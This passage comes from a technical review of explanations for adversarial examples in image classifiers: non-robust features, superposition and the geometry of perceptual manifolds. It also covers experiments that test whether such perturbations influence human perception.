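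Goh's other comment found a flaw in the definitions. Mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless one that is easy to perturb gives a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although it contains no fragile information about the class. Goh contrasts this with a sum of many weak, fragile features, each almost useless alone, which seems closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definitions had this flaw but argued that the fixed-target experiment rules out such mixtures. Perturbing a mixture would flip only its useless part, so a network trained on the result would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class.

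Eric Wallace suggested that the second network might simply be copying the first, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the second network can't be copying the first one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different designs. It may well be copying features, but that restates their own explanation. The copied features can help with an unaltered photograph of a dog only if that photograph contains them. This seems a good answer to the objection, since the test pictures contained none of the first network's perturbations.

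Nakkiran showed that some adversarial perturbations contain nothing useful. The method looks for a change that misleads one network f but leaves ten others, trained from different random starting weights, with the correct answer. It minimizes

L(f, x + δ, target class) + average over i of L(f_i, x + δ, correct class)

where L is the error and f_i are the ten other networks. The resulting perturbations worked on f 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations of the same size transferred 52.1% of the time.

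Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds:

| Perturbations in the training pictures | Gave the correct label | Followed the visible object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferable | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on the non-transferable adversarial examples learned almost nothing that helped with real pictures. Nakkiran also built an artificial task that shows how a vulnerability can arise without any non-robust features in the data. The pictures are all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per value. But a network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels changed its answer for almost every test picture when each value changed by 0.01. It had been robust after its first pass through the training data.

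Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that such bugs exist. They claim that building models without bugs won't be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because such models can still use fragile features that predict the label. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their account, since the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

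Their reply cited the 43.7% against 16.2% as evidence that networks rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, but this part of the reply holds less generally. In Nakkiran's version of the experiment, which limited the change to each pixel value, networks trained on ordinary perturbations more often classified images by the visible object. Evidently, how the experimenter makes the perturbations affects which features a network relies on more.

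### Features that help with only one kind of learning

Li and colleagues raised a different doubt, arguing that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns, whereas non-robust features seem to help only with the task they came from.

Li and colleagues tested this with supervised learning, which uses labels, and three methods that don't: matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. They used each method to train networks on CIFAR-10 pictures containing either robust or non-robust features. They then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with unaltered pictures. Robust features kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy with every method, while non-robust features kept only 31% with their worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes,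 non-robust features kept 64.5% with supervised learning and 14.1% with noise removal.

These non-robust features came from a supervised network, which may have given supervised learning an advantage, so Li and colleagues also extracted features from networks trained in the other three ways. They found the same pattern. For example, features from the matching task gave 60.0% accuracy with that task and 18.7% with supervised learning. Perturbations transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained in different ways.

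Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of learning. Their results support the claim that the features are specific, but don't show that they carry no information. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and a network that correctly labels new photographs has learned features that do. There is little reason to expect a method that works without labels to preserve a faint pattern when the visible content makes up nearly all of the picture. The results do, however, count against the idea that non-robust features are basic properties of images that any learning system would pick up.

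### Separating features from bugs

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measures how common each kind of perturbation is using sister networks, which have the same design and training as the attacked network but different random starting weights. Sister networks usually learn similar features, so a perturbation that changes a shared feature should affect their answers too. Crawford and colleagues call a perturbation that affects only the attacked network an adversarial bug.

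For each perturbed picture, they average the answers of four sisters and compute

score = D(answer to the original, answer to the perturbed picture) / D_typical

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. D_typical is its average for pairs of real pictures from the two classes. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the sisters' output as much as replacing the picture with a real one from the target class would, and a score near 0 means it hardly changed their output.

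The two kinds of perturbation also behave differently when the picture changes slightly. Crawford and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures towards a target class, then flipped, cropped and slightly rotated them and varied their colours, as in the network's training. With ordinary perturbations, the network still gave the target class for 95.1% of the pictures. With non-transferable ones, made by Nakkiran's method, it gave the target class for only 3.9% and the correct class for 85.7%. Ordinary perturbations survive these changes, as real features do, while non-transferable ones seem to depend on an exact arrangement of pixels.

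The next table gives the share of successful perturbations that are likely bugs, meaning those with a score below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that looks for weights whose close neighbours also give a low error.

| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
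| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Many of the smallest perturbations that fool an ordinary network exploit bugs, but almost none do at 8/255, the usual test size for CIFAR-10. Reversing a shared feature seems to take a larger change than exploiting a bug. When the size limit is large enough to allow that change, attacks that follow the gradient mostly change features, perhaps because training shaped the gradient around those features.

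Sharpness-aware minimization removes many of the bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before. Changing the shared features took an average of about 3 brightness steps per pixel value with or without sharpness-aware minimization, compared with 13 after adversarial training. A network can therefore become somewhat more robust while still relying on the same features.

The same measure could explain the weak results with rebuilt pictures. At 8/255, a network trained on them kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Fewer than 10% of successful perturbations scored below 0.1, whereas most should have had low scores if the rebuilt pictures had removed non-robust features and left only bugs. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned non-robust features again, because the features of a robust network can contain fragile parts that predict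 the label.

A high score shows that networks share a sensitivity, but it doesn't directly show that the sensitivity is useful, since sister networks could also share a defect. The evidence linking sharing to usefulness comes from a repeat of the relabelling experiment, in which networks that learned from ordinary random-target perturbations scored 62.0% on real pictures, while those that learned from non-transferable ones scored 11.3%, close to guessing. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to form a continuum, so the cut-off at 0.1 is a choice of convenience, and a different one would give different proportions of each kind.

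### Fragile features that mislead on ordinary photographs

Non-robust features predict the label on average, so in some pictures they should suggest the wrong label. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such pictures among the 50,000 unaltered photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one.

| Result | Photographs |
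|---|---|
| Both networks right | 33,071 |
| Only the ordinary network right | 5,002 |
| Only the robust network right | 2,140 |
| Both networks wrong | 9,787 |

The 2,140 photographs in the third row make up 4.3% of the total and about 18% of the ordinary network's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues call the misleading signals in them natural jammers. When they removed the fine detail from these photographs, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. Removing fine detail from the photographs that only the ordinary network had got right lowered its accuracy, which fell from 100% to 23.7% with a stronger filter.

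The fine detail of a jammed photograph doesn't mislead the network by itself. Zhang and colleagues combined this detail with the coarse structure of another photograph that both networks had recognised, and the network gave the combination the jammed photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The set of jammed photographs also changes easily. After the researchers cropped 2% off the edges, 738 of the 2,140 photographs were no longer jammed, but 873 new ones were. Networks of different designs also had few jammed photographs in common.

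At least some of the photographs may have a simpler explanation. The ordinary network got every jammed photograph wrong by definition, so any alteration that flips borderline answers can only raise its accuracy on them. Two ordinary networks would also disagree about some pictures by chance. The opposite effects of filtering fit the idea that fine detail sometimes helps and sometimes interferes, but part of the 4.3% is probably ordinary inconsistency.

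### How much of the phenomenon this explains

Non-robust features explain most successful attacks of the usual size on ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks. At 8/255, nearly every perturbation that Crawford and colleagues made also moved the sister networks, and relabelling experiments show that ordinary perturbations carry information about real pictures. The explanation is less complete for very small perturbations and for adversarially trained networks, where bugs made up roughly a third of the successes at 8/255. These shares come from small pictures and ResNets, so applying them to large vision-language models would require comparable measurements on those models.

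The relabelling experiments also don't measure how much a normal network depends on non-robust features, only how well a network can do when it has little else to learn from. The accuracy lost in adversarial training gives a rough idea of what these features add when robust ones are available too. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.3% to 90.8%. That suggests non-robust features help modestly on this task, though adversarial training may lower accuracy for other reasons too.

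The account also doesn't explain why networks learn these particular patterns so easily. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that some network designs might pick up fragile features that others would miss, so the data alone can't explain it. Rival explanations attribute adversarial examples to the way networks store features or to the geometry of image space. It is also unknown whether people could learn to notice the patterns, because these experiments tested only networks.

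## Explanations from superposition and from the geometry of image space

Non-robust features are patterns in the pictures themselves. In one rival explanation, adversarial examples result from superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. In another, they result from how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class.

### Why stored features interfere

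A layer with n units produces n numbers, so its activity is a point in a space of n dimensions. Researchers often treat each feature as a direction in this space and the activity h as a sum:

h = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … + a_k f_k

Here a_i is the strength of feature i in the current picture, and f_i is its direction, a vector of length 1. The next layer can read off feature j by measuring how far h extends along f_j:

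f_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (f_i · f_j)

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but n dimensions can hold only n such directions, so if there are more than n features, some must overlap. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the overlap f_i · f_j has a typical size (root mean square) of at least 0.2, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

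This does little harm on ordinary pictures, because most features are absent from most pictures. Suppose a layer of 20 dimensions stores 100 features, and the whisker feature overlaps with each of the others by 0.2, some positively and some negatively. A photograph of a kitchen activates four other features, each at a strength of 0.5. The false signal for whiskers is then at most 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the network can remove it by setting any signal below 0.5 to zero.

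An attacker can instead change all 99 other features by only 0.05 each, raising those that overlap positively with whiskers and lowering the rest. The false signal becomes 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99, about twice the threshold. Changing the whiskers feature by 0.05 would add only 0.05. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, with features in place of pixels. But if the limit were on the total change instead of the change to each feature, these overlaps would increase the largest possible signal only about 2.2 times.

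### Toy models and the indirect evidence from ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on toy models trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct the original 100 values. The input values are the features, so experimenters can measure superposition exactly. They can also control it by changing how rare the features are. The network stores few features when all of them are always present, and more as they become rarer.

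Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, varying how often features were present from 100% to 10% of the time. They attacked each model with a change to the input equal in size to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The dip makes some sense, because a feature can only lower the signal of its opposite, and the output units turn negative signals into zero. Making features rarer also changes the data, which complicates the comparison, but they argue that this should have made the models with more superposition look less vulnerable.

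Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features per dimension, and ordinary models had about twice as much interference as adversarially trained ones. Some of the trained models resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 that had been trained on ImageNet against perturbations of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. With the same number of entries, it rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, and they could think of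 no other cause. However, the activity of robust networks may vary along fewer directions, which would make it easier to rebuild even if their features overlapped just as much.

They also counted the dictionary entries that attacks activated. In ResNet18's last stage, ordinary pictures activated 126 entries on average and pictures perturbed in many steps activated 351. One-step attacks barely changed the count (128). The increase to 351 would be expected if strong attacks work by activating many features slightly, but unfamiliar activity may simply take more entries to describe.

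Nobody can yet vary the amount of superposition in a real network while holding everything else fixed. As Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, this means nobody has tested whether superposition makes real networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, or how much.

### Which features adversarial training removes

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy model to connect superposition with non-robust features. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong and 70 were weak, with values 30 times smaller, to represent non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. A model with ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to store.

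The result is clean partly because the experiment's design made it easy to get. With the settings Elimadi gives, an attack of the permitted size is at least about five times the value of an active weak feature, so it can erase the feature. The toy model also has no labels to predict, so its weak features are fragile but not useful in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

Results from trained image classifiers are less tidy. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but they estimated the number of features from how evenly the activity spreads over the dictionary:

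F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

where p_i is entry i's share of all activity. If four entries have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training lowered F by up to 60% in tasks with ten classes, but raised it to as much as double in tasks with two. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers gained up to four times as many. A network can evidently become more robust while storing more features, so robustness doesn't always mean less superposition. Superposition could still explain the vulnerability, because a larger number of features could interfere less if the network arranges them well, and F doesn't measure the arrangement.

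### Giving every class its own dimension

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. In its toy task, the input contains an amount of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most. A computer can recompute the correct answer after any perturbation, so an attack counts only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

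The network has to pass the evidence through a layer with a fixed number of dimensions. When this layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempted attacks all failed. With more classes than dimensions, robust accuracy fell steeply:

| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
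| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The theory also predicts the shape of the attack. To turn class j into class k, the best perturbation changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to

w_c · (w_k − w_j)

where w_c is the direction that stands for class c. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found were nearly parallel to this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match).

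Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions again predicted the attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89 between prediction and result over all attacks. For example, a perturbation that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the directions implied. With ten dimensions, the correlation dropped to 0.16 because the classes hardly overlapped any more.

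Networks with enough dimensions for every class were still easy to fool. Under attack at 2/255, the network with two dimensions classified 11.5% of pictures correctly and the one with ten classified 13.8%. Of the pictures each had classified correctly before the attack, the two-dimensional network still got about 20% right and the ten-dimensional one about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the similar scores as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. The scores also suggest that overlap between classes in the last layer isn't the main reason these networks are vulnerable. Features in earlier layers could still interfere with each other, because the experiment didn't control those. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that other causes can do the same.

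### How much of image space a class fills

The second explanation concerns which images a network assigns to each class, rather than what happens inside the network. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images for which the network gives that class a probability above some threshold, usually 90%. They argue that these manifolds fill so much of image space that every image lies close to the manifold of every class.

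Such a set has too many images to list, so they sample it with a method related to projected gradient descent. The search starts from an image of random pixels and raises the probability of the chosen class step by step until it passes the threshold. The search has no limit ε on how much the image can change, so each pixel can take any valid brightness value.

From up to a million samples, they compute how the variation spreads over different directions. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

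d = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Three directions with equal variance give d = 3. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. A second method, used as a check, compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. The method underestimates d when d is large, so its results for networks are lower limits.

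| Set of CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Estimate from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images accepted by a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the standard network's set extends almost equally in every direction. At ImageNet's resolution, the set for an ordinary ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's sets were just as large, even for a caption of random letters. However, the threshold for CLIP was a similarity of 0.6 between picture and caption. Real photographs reach only about 0.3 with simple captions, so these sets contain no ordinary photographs.

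### Why a fuller set lies closer

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model the accepted set as an ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. Two random images differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 per pixel value, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, none of this gap can close, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid reaches part or all of the way to the image, and the second term is whatever distance remains.

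For D = 3,072, the first term is 509 when d is 20, 470 when d is 250, and 2 when d is 3,060. The total doesn't fall that far because the ellipsoid's size is limited. In simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for sets with few dimensions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

These numbers don't fully explain adversarial examples. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has a squared length of about 3, so it is too small to cover even a distance of 50. The model also implies that shrinking a set from 250 dimensions to 20 would increase the squared distance by only 8%. Yet the most robust CIFAR-10 networks still fail on more than a quarter of attacked pictures. If the ellipsoid is a fair model, the remaining excess dimensions are unlikely to be the reason.

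Measurements on real networks follow the predicted trend. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had accepted sets with fewer dimensions, and the sets with fewer dimensions lay further from random images. The squared distance ranged from nearly zero to about 600. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern. Attacks start from photographs, and distances from photographs closely tracked those from random images but were slightly shorter.

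Some of this correlation comes from how robustness is defined. A robust network has no other class within a small distance of a photograph, so its accepted sets would tend to be further away whatever their dimension. The 90% threshold may add to the effect. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks assign only 60% to 70% confidence to test photographs that they classify correctly, while standard networks often assign 95% or more. At 90%, the search has to find images that a robust network accepts more confidently than a typical photograph, which probably makes its accepted sets smaller and more distant.

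Most samples from the accepted sets look like noise, including those of a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, but there were a few exceptions. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the search turned random starting pictures into a recognisable horse, dog and deer. These came from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, among the lowest in the study. A network with a robust accuracy of 60% produced a recognisable dog and horse from sets of around 300 dimensions. These examples are suggestive because the search had no access to real photographs and was not rewarded for producing pictures that people could recognise. But Salvatore and colleagues judged by eye which samples were recognisable, and ran no test with human observers.

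### Is the comparison with people fair?

The network's set contains every image it accepts, but the human figure of 10 to 20 dimensions is based only on photographs. People also accept images that no camera would produce. Anyone who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it after a slight change to any of the 3,072 pixel values, in either direction. The human set therefore also has 3,072 dimensions in the strict geometric sense, as does the set of any network whose probabilities vary smoothly, including the most robust one.

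This objection is weaker against the participation ratio, which measures how evenly variation is spread. Suppose the photographs of a class have an average variance of 0.06 per pixel value, which is typical of CIFAR-10, and a participation ratio of 10. Adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 raises the ratio only to 10.3, and much stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, raises it to about 13.6. Tolerance for noise can't explain a gap between 10 and 3,060, at least by this measure. The estimate from neighbours is more sensitive to noise because it depends on small distances, which noise affects most.

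The difference in sampling is harder to dismiss. The network's samples began as random noise, which has a participation ratio close to 3,072, and a standard network accepted them after only a small change, so their high dimension comes partly from the noise. If experimenters had instead collected photographs that the same network accepts, they would have found about 10 dimensions, since it confidently accepts most photographs of the class. To sample the human set the way they sampled the network's, they would have to start from noise and alter it until people saw a cat. People also recognise cats in cartoons, silhouettes and photographic negatives, so the human set must be more varied than CIFAR-10's photographs.

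An earlier study with a different method suggests that the large sets aren't just a product of starting from noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from training photographs of other classes and allowed changes only along a limited number of random directions. A plane and a line in a room usually meet because their dimensions, 2 and 1, add up to 3. By the same reasoning, if a search along d random directions in a D-dimensional image space reliably reaches a class, that class's set must have about D − d dimensions. In a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, every class's set had more than 3,000 dimensions. The search didn't limit the size of the change, so we can't infer much from this result about how close the sets are.

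When Fort and colleagues compared networks, they found that the more accurate ones, and those less affected by ordinary distortions such as blur, had sets with more dimensions. This trend is the opposite of the one in the 2026 results, but they may both be real, because resistance to ordinary distortions is different from resistance to adversarial perturbations. Their finding does mean that a low dimension is not a general sign of a better or more human-like network.

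Standard networks confidently name an object in countless images that look like noise to people, and such images lie close to almost any starting point. These findings still hold, and neither depends on an estimate of dimension. The ratio of 3,060 to 10 implies a more precise comparison of the two sets than anyone has made.

### Where the explanations conflict

The three explanations could all be true of the same attack, because they partly address different things. Non-robust features explain what a perturbation adds to a picture, superposition explains how a network can misread the picture, and the geometric account explains how far the picture has to move. A network that uses many faint patterns has more features to store, as in Elimadi's toy model, and will also accept more noise images in which some of those patterns occur by chance.

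Salvatore and colleagues argue that reliance on non-robust features can't explain why robust networks have smaller accepted sets overall, instead of merely ignoring certain features. But the shrinkage fits the feature account well enough, since a network that stopped responding to many faint patterns would also stop accepting noise images that it had accepted because of those patterns.

The sharper disagreement is over whether a perturbation must contain real information about the class. In the superposition account, it can work by activating unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target. This seems hard to reconcile with the results of Ilyas and colleagues, whose relabelled pictures were enough for new networks to learn to classify real photographs. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are themselves useful. Stevinson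 and colleagues' formula gives a more specific answer. When the class directions have equal length, w_k · (w_k − w_j) is always positive, so the best perturbation adds both interference and some real evidence for the target class, and a second network could learn from that evidence.

Transfer between networks doesn't settle the matter either. In the toy task, only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs varied independently, because each network arranged its features differently. When strongly patterned correlations in the data led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Depending on the data, superposition could therefore produce both the perturbations that Crawford and colleagues attribute to shared features and the ones they call bugs.

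An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by using artificial pictures with planted patterns, some bold and some faint, that all predict the label. The experimenter would then know which features were useful, as in the toy models, and could change one thing at a time. The table gives the result to expect if each explanation were the main cause of vulnerability.

| Change | Non-robust features | Superposition | Large accepted sets |
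|---|---|---|---|
| Give the network room for every feature, with the same pictures | Still vulnerable | Robust | Robust only if the sets shrink |
| Remove the faint patterns, but keep the features overlapping | Robust | Still vulnerable | Robust only if the sets shrink |
| Teach the network to reject noise images, but keep the faint patterns and the overlap | Still vulnerable | Still vulnerable | More robust |

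Existing experiments have partly tested these changes. Stevinson and colleagues made the first change in a toy task and eliminated the attacks, but the task contained no faint patterns, so it could not reveal non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues attempted the second change with their rebuilt pictures, but Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on these pictures had learned non-robust features again. The third change would test whether the size of the accepted set matters by itself, but none of the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared had been trained specifically to shrink that set.

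## Tests of people and networks on the same altered images

Most experiments on why perturbations work have tested only networks, on the assumption that people see an altered picture just as they saw the original. Several groups have tested this assumption by showing the altered pictures to people. The perturbations influence people too, though far less than they influence networks.

### Brief glimpses of perturbed pictures

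People recognise a clear photograph of a cat almost every time, so it is hard to measure any effect a perturbation has on them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the task harder by showing each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, then flickering noise for a fifth of a second. The 38 participants chose between two categories, such as cat and dog or spider and snake.

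The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is enough to notice. The researchers designed them to fool ten CNNs at once and added a filter that imitates the eye's blur away from the centre of gaze, so that the perturbations would not depend on detail people can't see. As a control, they added the same perturbations upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but stopped the pattern from lining up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the originals succeeded on 57% to 89%.

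People also made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones, although the difference was only marginal for spiders and snakes. In another test, neither available answer was right. For example, participants might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the class the image had been perturbed towards more often than chance. This is stronger evidence than the extra mistakes, because a perturbation that only degraded the image would not favor "dog" over "cat".

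With unlimited time, people generally still gave the original label. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback within the brain, which takes time, may protect people. But people might instead be vulnerable to other perturbations that attacks on these networks wouldn't find.

### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labelled a picture. Many of the pictures in their eight experiments were artificial patterns, such as a golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel" with high confidence. When participants were given AlexNet's label and a random one, they chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time. In a later experiment with 48 labels, people agreed with the network about equally often whether they were asked to predict its answer or to say what the picture was.

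Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance, which was often close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this exaggerates the agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the network. By this standard, 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with it too. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement:

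| Pictures and choices | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight pictures to match to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
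| 3D objects with a misleading surface, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement also depended on which other labels people could choose. One pattern that the network labeled "volcano" contains a glowing orange curve, which makes "volcano" an easy choice if the other labels are random. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Across ten pictures, competing labels like these lowered agreement from 49.8% to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. The network had been over 99% confident in its own label, even though the competing labels were among its 1,000 classes.

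The choice of picture mattered just as much. For each of ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues used a pilot study to find the patterns that looked most and least like the network's label. People agreed with the network well above chance on the best patterns and below chance on the worst. This gap was expected because the researchers had selected the pictures to produce it, but it shows that a network and a person can agree on one "penguin" pattern without having the same idea of what a penguin looks like.

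People therefore seem to notice some of the colours and curves that networks respond to, but can rarely identify one object from them. Most of the patterns were also plainly visible. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, where the changes are tiny and spread over the whole picture.

### Choosing between nearly identical pictures

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such faint changes by showing people two versions of the same picture side by side until they chose one. If both show the same omelette and the question is which looks more like a cat, the omelette itself can't favor either picture, because only the perturbations differ.

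The perturbations changed pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how far people's choices moved from 50% in the direction the networks predicted.

| Participants | The two versions | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 389 | One perturbed to look more like its own class to networks, the other less | 3 to 5 points |
| 396 | One perturbed towards a wrong class, the other with the same perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points |
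| 389 | Each perturbed towards a different wrong class | 5 to 7 points |

The effect grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was statistically reliable even at 2 steps.

Each experiment has a weakness that the others help to offset. In the first, one version of a cat might have looked more cat-like because it was sharper. The flipped perturbations in the second rule out a difference in the amount of noise, but the unflipped versions still looked slightly more distorted, though a further test suggested that people were not choosing on that basis. In the third, participants answered an odd question, since neither omelette looks much like a cat. But they chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class the question named, which a general difference in sharpness or distortion can't explain.

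People and networks must therefore be sensitive to some of the same patterns. The networks determined the direction of each perturbation, and participants did not know the networks' answers. Their choices could favor the target class only if the perturbation also made the picture look slightly more like that class to them.

Their sensitivity is far from equal, however. At 2 steps, people in the third experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. Suppose an observer detects the pattern in a share q of the trials and guesses in the rest. The expected score is then

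q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

which gives q = 4% for people and about 71% for the network. Inattention may account for a little of the gap. But the task also makes the effect on people easier to find, because the visible object no longer competes with the perturbation. When people classified single pictures in the normal way, they made few errors even at 16 steps, whereas much smaller changes can reverse an ordinary network's answer.

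A 2-point lean is also too small for an individual to notice. One person would have to make about 2,500 choices before a score of 52% differed from guessing by two standard errors. Veerabadran and colleagues detected the effect by combining the choices of hundreds of people. The patterns do affect people's choices slightly, but nobody could use them to tell which picture had been altered towards "cat".

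The perturbations were designed to fool several networks at once, which favors features that networks share. The results may not extend to perturbations that exploit a bug in a single network, such as those Nakkiran made.

The type of network also made some difference. In another experiment, 396 people compared perturbations made against a CNN with perturbations made against a transformer, at 16 steps, and more often chose the transformer's version as closer to the target class. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely, and people tended to choose versions with stronger edges in the perturbation, though the correlation was only 0.16. When the researchers tested the two networks' perturbations separately, their effects on people did not reliably differ.

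### Pictures that fool robust networks

Perturbations affect people much more strongly when they are made against a network that is itself hard to fool. Bartoldson and colleagues tested three raters on the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that their best network got wrong. The raters were about 25% less accurate on these pictures than on the unaltered versions. Of these pictures, 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. About 280 of the 727 (39%) seemed to show a different object, and most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. That is about one in nine of the pictures that had fooled the network. The rest of the 727 were ambiguous.

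A likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns, so an attack has to change something larger that people also use, such as an outline. CIFAR-10 pictures are also so small that altering a few pixels can add an ear or remove a leg. Bartoldson and colleagues cite similar findings for larger ImageNet pictures, where people were easier to fool with perturbations made against robust networks.

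The 25% estimate is rough because the raters classified the attacked pictures before the originals, and familiarity may have helped them with the originals. Still, the study shows that robust networks and people can make the same mistake.

### Model metamers

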